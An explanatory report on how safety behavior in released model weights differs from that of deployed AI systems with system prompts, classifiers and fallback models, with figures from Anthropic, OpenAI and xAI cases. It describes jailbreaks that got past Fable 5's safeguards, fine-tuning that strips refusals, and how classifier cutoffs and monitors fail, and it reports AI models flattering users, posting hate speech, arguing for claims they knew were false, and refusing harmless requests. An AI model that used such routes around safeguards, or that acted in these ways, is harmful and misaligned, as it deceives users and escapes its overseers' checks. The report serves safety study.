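# Studying released AI model weights versus studying deployed AI systems

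## What is the difference between a released model and a deployed AI system?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it can do is encoded in its weights, a long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which is called an open-weight release. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have made such releases. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that their developers control, and customers pay for access.

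Most people never use a model's weights alone. They use a product in which a company has added instructions, filters, tools, stored notes and monitoring to the model. The model and these additions together make up the deployed system. Outside researchers can examine every weight in a published model, but how much they can learn about the deployed system this way depends on whether safe and unsafe behavior comes from the weights or from the additions.

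### What training puts into the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, gives the standard account of training. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this process across billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. It produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does not yet work well as an assistant.

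In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward good outputs and penalize bad ones (reinforcement learning). This is mostly where a model learns to refuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, describes how OpenAI first filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the pre-training data. In post-training, OpenAI then taught the models to decline requests for things like illicit advice, and to keep declining when a user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a refusal.

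The download therefore contains no list of banned topics and no separate refusal setting. The same numbers hold the tendency to refuse and the knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Learned refusal travels with the weights onto any machine that runs them, even if no company is involved, but further training can remove it. Before the release, OpenAI deliberately did this with an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe prompts, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. A version without refusal training is called a helpful-only model, and developers use such versions to test what a model can do when it isn't refusing.

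### One request through a deployed system

Suppose an employee of a small firm tells a coding assistant, "The login page has been failing since Tuesday. Find out why and fix it."

Before the model receives any of this, the surrounding software assembles a longer text. It begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or the business that runs the assistant. The instructions might be to work only on this firm's code and to ask before changing anything on the live site. The system prompt can also include safety rules, as the one on Anthropic's chat site claude.ai does. The next part may be memory, which is information the system stored in earlier sessions, such as the fact that the firm moved to a new database last month. The employee's two sentences go at the end. Models learn in training to rank these sources by priority. For example, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss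 models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and both over what the user types.

A safety classifier may then check the request. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. These classifiers are trained separately and make their own errors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. For example, a classifier might block an innocent question about a broken login page because it is fairly similar to questions about breaking into one.

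If nothing blocks the request, the model runs. It produces text, some of which may be a tool call, such as a structured request to open a certain file. The model can't open the file itself, so the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, reads the request, checks it against the permissions, opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input. Then the model runs again. A repair like this one could take dozens of rounds, and in each the harness might allow an action, block it or pause for the employee's approval.

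Many systems also check the model's outputs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI combines safety training in the model with extra layers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs. When a system flags an exchange, it may use a fallback, which sends the request to a different, usually less capable model instead of returning an error message. At the June launch, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the fallback for flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying the newly launched model's abilities, and told the user when this happened. The fallback can change between versions. For the version released in November 2026, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.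 Customers who connect their own software to the model have to configure the fallback themselves. Two people can therefore send the same words to "Fable 5.2" on the same day and have them handled differently.

The last layer works after the system has sent its answer. Some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless, so a classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days.

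Products differ in which of these steps they include and in what order. A plain chatbot may have no tools, and a company's internal assistant may have no classifiers.

### What an open-weight release contains

The gpt-oss release of August 2025 illustrates the difference well because OpenAI also runs large products and was explicit about what the release left out. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single data-center graphics processor. The smaller one has 20.9 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI released the weights with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, and a chat format, which marks who wrote each message and who is meant to see it. OpenAI warns that the models won't perform at their best without the correct format, so even a "bare" model needs a little software around it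 to run properly.

| Part of a deployed system | In the gpt-oss release? |
|---|---|
| Weights, including learned refusal | Yes |
| Tokenizer and chat format | Yes |
| System prompt | A default; the deployer writes the real one |
| Harness | Basic reference versions for web browsing and running Python code |
| Memory across sessions | No |
| Input and output classifiers | No |
| Fallback to another model | No |
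| Monitoring after the fact | No; users can report violations through a form |

OpenAI called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems. It wrote that some of these developers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. For example, OpenAI left the models' written reasoning unrestricted and advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered. OpenAI also published an open-weight classifier, which it presented in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, but it is a separate download, and developers decide whether to use it and whether to act on its results.

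Once the weights are released, the developer can't add a layer it forgot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how released models differ from hosted ones: nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them where no one is monitoring.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code that others would need to replicate the model. Few of the best-known models are open source in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for its training data. A researcher with a typical open-weight model can therefore inspect the trained model but has to guess at much of what went into training it.

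### Model, harness and environment

Agents, systems in which a model takes actions through tools, need a slightly more formal description. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a test of whether office agents can be led step by step into unsafe actions, write an agentic system as

$$S = (M, H, E)$$

Here $M$ is the model, which takes in text and produces more text and sometimes a request for an action. $H$ is the harness, which determines the set of actions $A_H$ that the model can request and the set of observations $O_H$ that it can receive. Permissions, logging and memory belong to $H$. $E$ is the environment, the part of the world that the actions change, such as a folder of files, a database or a website.

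At step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. The harness builds an observation $o_t$ from that state and the history so far. The model reads the observation and may request an action $a_t$. If the harness permits and carries out the action, the environment may move to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. In the login example, $s_t$ is the firm's code before an edit and $s_{t+1}$ is the code after it.

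The notation shows how one model can carry different risks in different products. A model without permission to write files can't damage them, whatever its weights would lead it to attempt. The same model can do far more damage with a full command line than with three narrow file tools. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that a model can't be called safe or unsafe without specifying which harness it runs in and what it can act on. Their notation has no separate letter for classifiers. In a chatbot without tools, $E$ hardly matters and the system prompt and classifiers matter most, so it is clearer to name those layers separately and keep $H$ for the software that runs the tools.

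### Measuring what a layer does

To find out what one layer contributes, the comparison has to hold the weights fixed and change only the layer. Comparing an open model from one company with a finished product from another changes everything at once. With the weights fixed, there is a simple measure. Let $f_{\text{bare}}$ be the rate at which the bare model fails on some set of test requests, and $f_{\text{deployed}}$ the rate on the same requests once the layer is in place. The share of failures that the layer removes is

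$$\text{share removed} = \frac{f_{\text{bare}} - f_{\text{deployed}}}{f_{\text{bare}}}$$

If the bare model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 test requests and the model with a system prompt gives them to 10, the system prompt prevents $(40-10)/40$, or 75%, of the failures. The other 25% occur despite both the prompt and any refusal behavior the model has learned.

The share of failures a layer removes depends on the layer, the model and the test set, so a classifier that removes 90% of failures on crude requests may remove a much smaller share on clever ones. The share is negative if the layer causes more failures than it prevents. It is undefined if the bare model never fails, because the calculation would divide by zero. This happens with some of the most serious agent failures, since a model without tools can't delete a database. A layer that blocks every request scores 100%. Bisconti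 and colleagues make the same point about agents, where a system that does nothing is safe only in a trivial sense. The share removed therefore means little without some measure of how well the system still handles ordinary work.

Adding the shares of two layers doesn't work either. Suppose a bare model fails on 100 requests. Layer A alone would remove 60 of these failures, and layer B alone would remove 70. The shares add up to an impossible 130% because the two layers catch some of the same failures.

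The natural repair is to multiply what gets through. A lets through 0.4 of the failures and B lets through 0.3, so the two together let through $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. That leaves 12 failures, for a combined share of 88%. But this assumes that B does exactly as well on the failures that A missed as it does on failures in general. The correct expression is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed})$$

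The second factor equals 0.3 only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise the same two layers can give quite different totals:

| How the misses overlap | Failures left, of 100 | Combined share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that gets past B also gets past A | 30 | 70% |
| A and B miss independently | 12 | 88% |
| Nothing gets past both | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, A adds nothing once B is present, although A looked reasonably effective alone. This makes it hard to say how much of a product's safety comes from a given layer, since the answer can depend on which other layers were already in place when someone measured it.

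The assumption of independence matters much more when there are many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and the last nine add nothing. Real layers fall somewhere in between, depending on how alike they are. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automated checks on agents' actions and found that a set of fixed rules paired with a language model missed about as much as multiplying their miss rates predicts, whereas two language models together missed nearly five times as much.

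### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Outsiders can rarely hold a commercial model's weights fixed, because they don't control them. Anthropic offers an unusually clean comparison because it sells one model in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic set up the first such pair in June 2026 and kept the arrangement for the newest pair, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable and Mythos of the same version behave differently on the same test, the difference should therefore come from the safeguards, not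 the weights.

Mythos is not quite a bare model, though. In one passage of the system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 a model with no safeguards, but its fuller description is that certain domain-specific safeguards are relaxed. Mythos also keeps whatever refusal behavior post-training put into the shared weights, so it isn't a helpful-only model either. Substituting its failure rate for $f_{\text{bare}}$ gives the share of failures that Fable's extra safeguards remove, but doesn't measure the effects of memory or harnesses.

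When a classifier flags a request to Fable and the system falls back to Opus, the answer comes from a different set of weights. If this happens during a test of Fable, the test partly measures Opus. This already affects public rankings. Mozilla reproduces one in which Fable 5's score is for the deployed system, including fallbacks, and places that score beside those of open-weight models. Anthropic has not published the weights of either configuration, so outsiders must rely on the company's statement that the weights are identical.

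## How much does the system prompt change a model's behavior?

The system prompt is the easiest layer to test with the weights held fixed, because it is only text. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic sent the model the same requests with and without a system prompt. The run without one went through the API, which customers use to connect their own software to the model. The other run used the model as it appears on claude.ai, with a near-final version of that site's prompt. Anthropic left its production classifiers and monitoring out of both runs, so any difference should come from the prompt.

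The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. An answer to a clearly harmful request counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm, whether the model refuses or steers toward something safer. Other requests touch on the same sensitive subjects but should be answered, so refusing them counts as an error. The values in the "failures removed" column below come from applying the formula for the share removed to Anthropic's figures.

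| Model | Harmless answers, no prompt | Harmless answers, claude.ai prompt | Failures removed | Benign requests refused, no prompt | Benign requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 91% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 76% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

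Fable 5.1 fails on 5.33% of the harmful requests without a system prompt and on 0.47% with it, so the prompt removes $(5.33 - 0.47)/5.33$, or about 91%, of the failures. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 60%. Within Anthropic's margins of error, the prompt removes at least 88% of Fable 5.1's failures and at most about 65% of Opus 5's, so the gap between the two models is too large to be noise.

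The prompt also changes which model looks safest. Adding it moves Fable 5.1 from last of the four models to level with the best, and Opus 5 from third place to last. A researcher who could test the models only without the prompt would have recommended Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, which is the right advice for a company that calls the API with no prompt of its own but the wrong advice for people who use claude.ai. All eight scores are above 94%, so the order shouldn't be given too much weight, but published comparisons of models often depend on gaps of this size.

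These are one company's figures for its own prompts, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. The 91% figure is not an estimate of how much a system prompt changes the behavior of ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Which failures the prompt fixes

Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the bare test comes from requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic describes a typical failure in which a user asks what dose of a drug to inject, and the model declines to name a dose but explains in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the answers about drugs actively discouraged using them, but graders still marked them as failures because of the procedural detail.

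Someone who works in addiction services might well defend some of those answers. Anthropic says it deliberately graded conservatively to see more kinds of failure, so part of the 5.33% reflects a strict house policy rather than serious danger. This probably helps explain why the prompt works so well here. A paragraph of text can specify which answers Anthropic's policy rules out, and the model doesn't have to gain or lose any ability to follow it.

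Anthropic seems to have used a system prompt to patch a weakness it had found in a model's weights. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes and found a new passage in the one for Fable 5.1 that rules out guidance on making or distributing illegal substances. Earlier Claude prompts also mentioned drugs, but they didn't include this passage. The weakness hasn't gone away. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

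System prompts complicate comparisons between models. Each model on claude.ai runs with its own prompt, so the gap between 91% for Fable 5.1 and 60% for Opus 5 may exist because Fable 5.1 is better at following safety instructions or because Anthropic gave it better instructions. To find out which, someone would have to run each model with the other's prompt.

### What the prompt costs

Every model in the table refuses more harmless requests with the prompt than without it. For Fable 5.1, the rate rises from 0% to 0.34%. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, because for every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers and causes three or four needless refusals.

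Real users don't send equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, though. If harmless questions about sensitive subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one (4.86 divided by 0.34), the prompt causes more refusals of harmless questions than of harmful ones. The ratio on a consumer chat site could easily be higher. The prompt may still be worth using, because refusing a question about medication usually does less harm than giving a would-be poisoner a usable answer.

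The system prompt's effect on refusals of benign requests also varies by subject. On disordered eating, the prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless answers from 95.69% to 99.43%, and the model refused no benign requests with or without it. On suicide and self-harm, the model already handled 99.30% of risky single messages well without the prompt, which left little room for improvement, and adding the prompt raised benign refusals from zero to 0.45%.

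### When the conversation goes on

Tests that use single messages understate how much the system prompt changes a model's behavior. Anthropic also tested models in whole conversations, with another model, Claude Opus 4.6, playing the user. Policy experts wrote the user's persona, aims and tactics, and the simulated user worked gradually toward something harmful. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

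In simulated conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 passed 84% without a system prompt and 100% with one. The single-message test had shown almost no difference, because the model already scored 99.90% without a system prompt. In the failed conversations, the simulated user claimed an academic or protective purpose, and the model accepted the claim and gave specific details about how groomers operate. Anthropic argues that the practical harm is small because literature on protecting children is equally detailed, but it still advises API developers to write their own safety instructions.

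The change on suicide and self-harm was larger still, from 60% to 94%. Anthropic reports that reviewers had noticed the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by agreeing that it brings relief. Before launch, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt that steers the model away from calling self-harm effective, even when the user says so first. The prompt already had a line against suggesting substitutes that cause physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. Anthropic says the new language only partially fixed the problem.

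The system prompt made no measurable difference on election integrity. Fable 5.1 passed 90% of the conversations without it and 88% with it, a drop well within the margin of error. These tests are noisy enough that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 58% and 54% on the self-harm conversations without a prompt, although they are the same model.

The system prompt fixed every child safety failure but did not fix the election failures, and one election transcript may suggest why. The simulated user kept asking for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together. The drug answers followed the same pattern, with a refusal followed by the useful information. A prompt that names drugs and self-harm may correct this pattern for those subjects and leave it in place elsewhere. This is a guess from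 one transcript, but if it is right, the prompt works more like a list of corrections than a general increase in caution.

### Prompts that make things worse

A model that follows good instructions can also follow bad ones. The system card also has an example of this, reported for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test that establishes what the model believes about a claim, uses a user or a system prompt to pressure it to say otherwise, and counts how often it contradicts that belief. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview.

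The decline came from system prompts that told the model to argue for false claims, such as that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its predecessors to comply. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the claims as false but argued for them anyway, partly because it judged the requests to be low-harm. This is arguably closer to playing a part than to lying, and an operator whose game features conspiracy theorists would want the model to do it. But the user can't see the system prompt and may not know that the model is playing a part.

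A system prompt's effect depends on the priority that the model learned in training to give system messages. A stronger tendency to obey system prompts could explain why the model that gained the most from Anthropic's safety instructions also gives way more readily to instructions to say false things. Two observations aren't enough to establish this, particularly as Fable 5.1 may simply have had the better prompt. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported that these open models were worse than its own hosted o4-mini at stopping users from overriding system messages, and warned that developers may get less protection from a system prompt as a result.

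The best-known case of a prompt causing harmful behavior involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code around the language model, not the model itself. The update had restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for about 16 hours. After running experiments, xAI's engineers traced the behavior to three instructions, which told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

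None of these lines is an instruction to be hateful, and the last two look innocuous. But Grok was replying to posts on X, some of them from extremists, and matching the tone of those threads meant joining in the hatred. xAI said that the lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

xAI's account is that of a company explaining its own scandal, though the method it describes is a good one: keep the weights, change the lines and see when the behavior stops. If xAI is right, the lines were necessary for what happened. They may not have been sufficient. Another company's model with the same three lines might have produced nothing worse than bad jokes, in which case some of the fault lies in how xAI trained Grok. Outsiders could check this by putting the three lines in front of a few open-weight models, along with the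 kind of thread that Grok was answering.

### When changing the prompt isn't enough

A few months earlier, OpenAI had a problem that came from new weights rather than the system prompt. On April 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a postmortem published on May 2, OpenAI traced this to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

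Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the updated model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A prompt might still be able to cure sycophancy, since OpenAI gave the new one less than a day before starting the rollback. But the company evidently, and sensibly, didn't want to depend on it. A question about injecting drugs is easy to recognize, so a prompt can specify how to respond to one. Flattery can turn up in feedback on a poem, in a business plan or in advice about a divorce, and in each case an instruction not to flatter has to counteract everything that training has rewarded. If so, prompts should work well against failures that somebody can name in advance and badly against ones that nobody has noticed yet.

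A system prompt is faster to change than a model. OpenAI could change its prompt in an evening, while reverting to an earlier model took a day, and training a corrected model takes longer. Companies will therefore tend to change the prompt first, and some of those fixes will stay in place. When they do, the product behaves better, but anyone who uses the weights without the prompt still gets the old behavior.

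### What published prompts let outsiders test

Some companies publish their system prompts, which is useful because the prompt is the one layer of a product that a researcher can copy and paste. An outsider can then repeat Anthropic's comparison through the API, or delete one paragraph at a time to see which ones matter, as xAI did after the Grok incident. The outsider can also give one model's prompt to another, which would settle whether Fable 5.1 is a better listener than Opus 5 or just had better instructions. These experiments also work on open-weight models, where adding a published prompt gives a rough idea of how much of the bare model's bad behavior would remain in a product.

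Testing is necessary because reading the prompt doesn't show which lines affect the model's behavior. Much of the text has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 includes web addresses for customers with technical questions and tips on writing a good request. The Opus 5 prompt has a passage for answering users who are puzzled by the fallback from Fable 5, with a quotation from Anthropic's blog for the model to draw on.

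Old versions of the system prompt are also useful. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that changes from one version to the next reveal decisions about the product. For example, an outsider who noticed the new drug paragraph would have had a reason to test Fable 5.1 on drug questions without the prompt, and would have found the bare model's weakest area.

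Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's whole system prompt. Willison asked Claude about rules for ending a conversation that don't appear in the published text. According to Claude's answer, those rules are in a different layer. Blocks for whichever features are switched on, such as memory, web search, past chats and file creation, follow the core prompt and aren't on the public page. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished.

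Leaked prompts fill some of the gap. Breunig worked from a copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt that someone had posted on GitHub. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to a leaked Fable 5.2 prompt of about 950,000 characters, which is longer than most novels. If that leak is genuine and complete, a test that uses only a short published core prompt leaves out nearly all of the text the model receives. Much of that text may have no bearing on safety, but someone would have to test it to find out, and outsiders can't easily confirm that a leaked copy is accurate.

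A company that publishes its prompt may not be running it. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after someone made an unauthorized change that made the bot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok went wrong again in July, people looked at the public files and blamed a line that instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line the same day, but in its apology it blamed three lines from the old instructions instead. By xAI's account, an outsider carefully testing the public prompt that week would have been testing the wrong text.

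Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the Fable comparison exactly. Anthropic could switch off its classifiers to measure the effect of the prompt alone, but it now requires external evaluations of its models to run with the blocking classifiers on. An outsider who sends the same harmful requests will therefore sometimes be measuring the effect of the classifier instead.

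## What do safety classifiers and fallback models change?

A system prompt can only change what the model reads, but a safety classifier can stop the model's answer from reaching the user. If a fallback model answers instead, test results can mix answers from both models, in proportions that depend on which questions the tester asks.

### How Fable intercepts a request

Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguard on Fable 5.1 as having two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The outputs of both stages together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

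Splitting the work this way presumably saves money. The main model computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing, whereas running a second language model over every message would be expensive. It also makes the safeguard partly dependent on the weights. Activations differ from model to model, so a probe built for one model won't simply work on another. Building a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a researcher with an open-weight model has but a company using Claude through the API doesn't.

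The design follows Anthropic's constitutional classifiers of 2025, which are trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For the cyber version, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks from its own automated attackers. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those would let someone do damage on a large scale.

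At its June launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. The biology filter was especially broad and sent most biology or chemistry requests, dangerous or not, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic took this approach because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and no longer trusted its older, narrower bioweapons filter to be enough.

The result of a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. Through the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the customer has turned on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to the older model automatically but recorded the switch in a log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that for the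 first two days, some flagged queries got a weakened answer with no notice.

### The safety margin

At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5 in the rest. But the rate varies widely by subject. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. A security engineer may therefore trigger the classifiers far more often than someone who uses Fable 5 to edit a novel.

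Many of the blocked requests are harmless, and Anthropic intends this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why with a diagram of requests ranging from clearly benign to clearly harmful. If the classifier's cutoff were exactly where harm begins, any dangerous request that it scored slightly too low would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the cutoff well into the benign range and calls the area between the cutoff and the ambiguous requests a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

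The margin also limits how useful a successful jailbreak is. A trick that gets a request slightly past the cutoff usually gets the attacker help with something in the margin, such as routine debugging, rather than a working attack. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic classified every jailbreak reported by then as minor. That is Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards, but the reasoning behind the margin is sound.

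Developers can move a classifier's cutoff without retraining the main model. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, by Anthropic's count, the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign questions. A finding about how restrictive "Fable" is can be out of date within a few weeks.

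### What blocking does to hacking ability

Before the June launch, Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged responses without a fallback. Anthropic reports that the model made no progress on any of the tests. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these runs, so the result applies to people who openly ask for help with an attack, not to people who disguise their requests.

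Fable 5.1, the product that most customers use, retains some hacking ability because it has a fallback model. In September, Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across every cyber capability test, which left Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, so it didn't publish separate scores. The classifiers hold back considerable ability. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Someone who stole the weights would get Mythos 5.1's full ability without the classifiers.

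Results against determined attackers are less clear-cut. An external bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the contractor Trajectory Labs tested for about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. Four sessions ended in an exploit, but in each a weaker second model supplied the critical steps. A well-funded attacker could work for much longer than 74 hours.

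### A new safeguard for the same weights

A classifier failure can lead to users losing access to a model, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

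Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also caused more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

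The safeguard changed without any change to the weights. If Anthropic's tests are right, the leaked help was of very little use to an attacker, since people could already get it elsewhere. The government's alarm makes more sense as a reaction to the other abilities the safeguards were blocking. A small gap in a weak model's safeguards exposes very little, but with the same gap on Fable 5, someone might be able to widen it and reach the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

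In April 2026, Anthropic released an earlier model with abilities like these, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. By June, Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough for a general release and launched Fable 5. Waiting for a better filter of this kind wouldn't help a developer that publishes weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

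### Scoring a mixture of two models

Once a system has a fallback, any score it gets is a blend. Let $f$ be the share of requests that the classifier diverts. The system's rate of anything, whether solved tasks or successful attacks, is then

$$R = (1 - f)\,R_{\text{main}} + f\,R_{\text{fallback}}$$

If the classifier diverts 10% of tasks to the fallback model, and the main model solves 80% of the tasks it handles while the fallback solves 60% of the rest, the system solves $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 78\%$ of all tasks.

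$R_{\text{main}}$ has to be the main model's rate on the requests it kept, and $R_{\text{fallback}}$ has to be the fallback model's rate on the requests it received. People usually know only each model's score on the whole test. Using those scores gives the right answer if the classifier diverts requests at random, but classifiers are designed to select particular requests.

A second form of the equation helps with this. Suppose that on the diverted requests the main model would have scored $m$, and that the fallback scores $b$. The requests that the main model keeps contribute equally to the guarded and the unguarded system, so they cancel, which leaves

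$$R_{\text{unguarded}} - R = f\,(m - b)$$

The cost of the safeguard is the share diverted times how much worse the fallback does on exactly those requests.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, many in areas like computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. In a footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened."

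The gap is 5.1 points, and $m - b$ can't exceed 100 points, so the classifiers must have diverted at least 5.1% of the trials, or about 50 of Fable's 990. If Opus 4.8 did 20 points worse on the diverted trials than Mythos 5.1 would have, the share was about a quarter. Either way, the classifiers intervened on many tasks that, judging by the benchmark's description, had little to do with hacking. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is only about twice what chance would typically produce and shouldn't be read more precisely than "about five points". The footnote refers to earlier safeguards, so customers may lose less than this.

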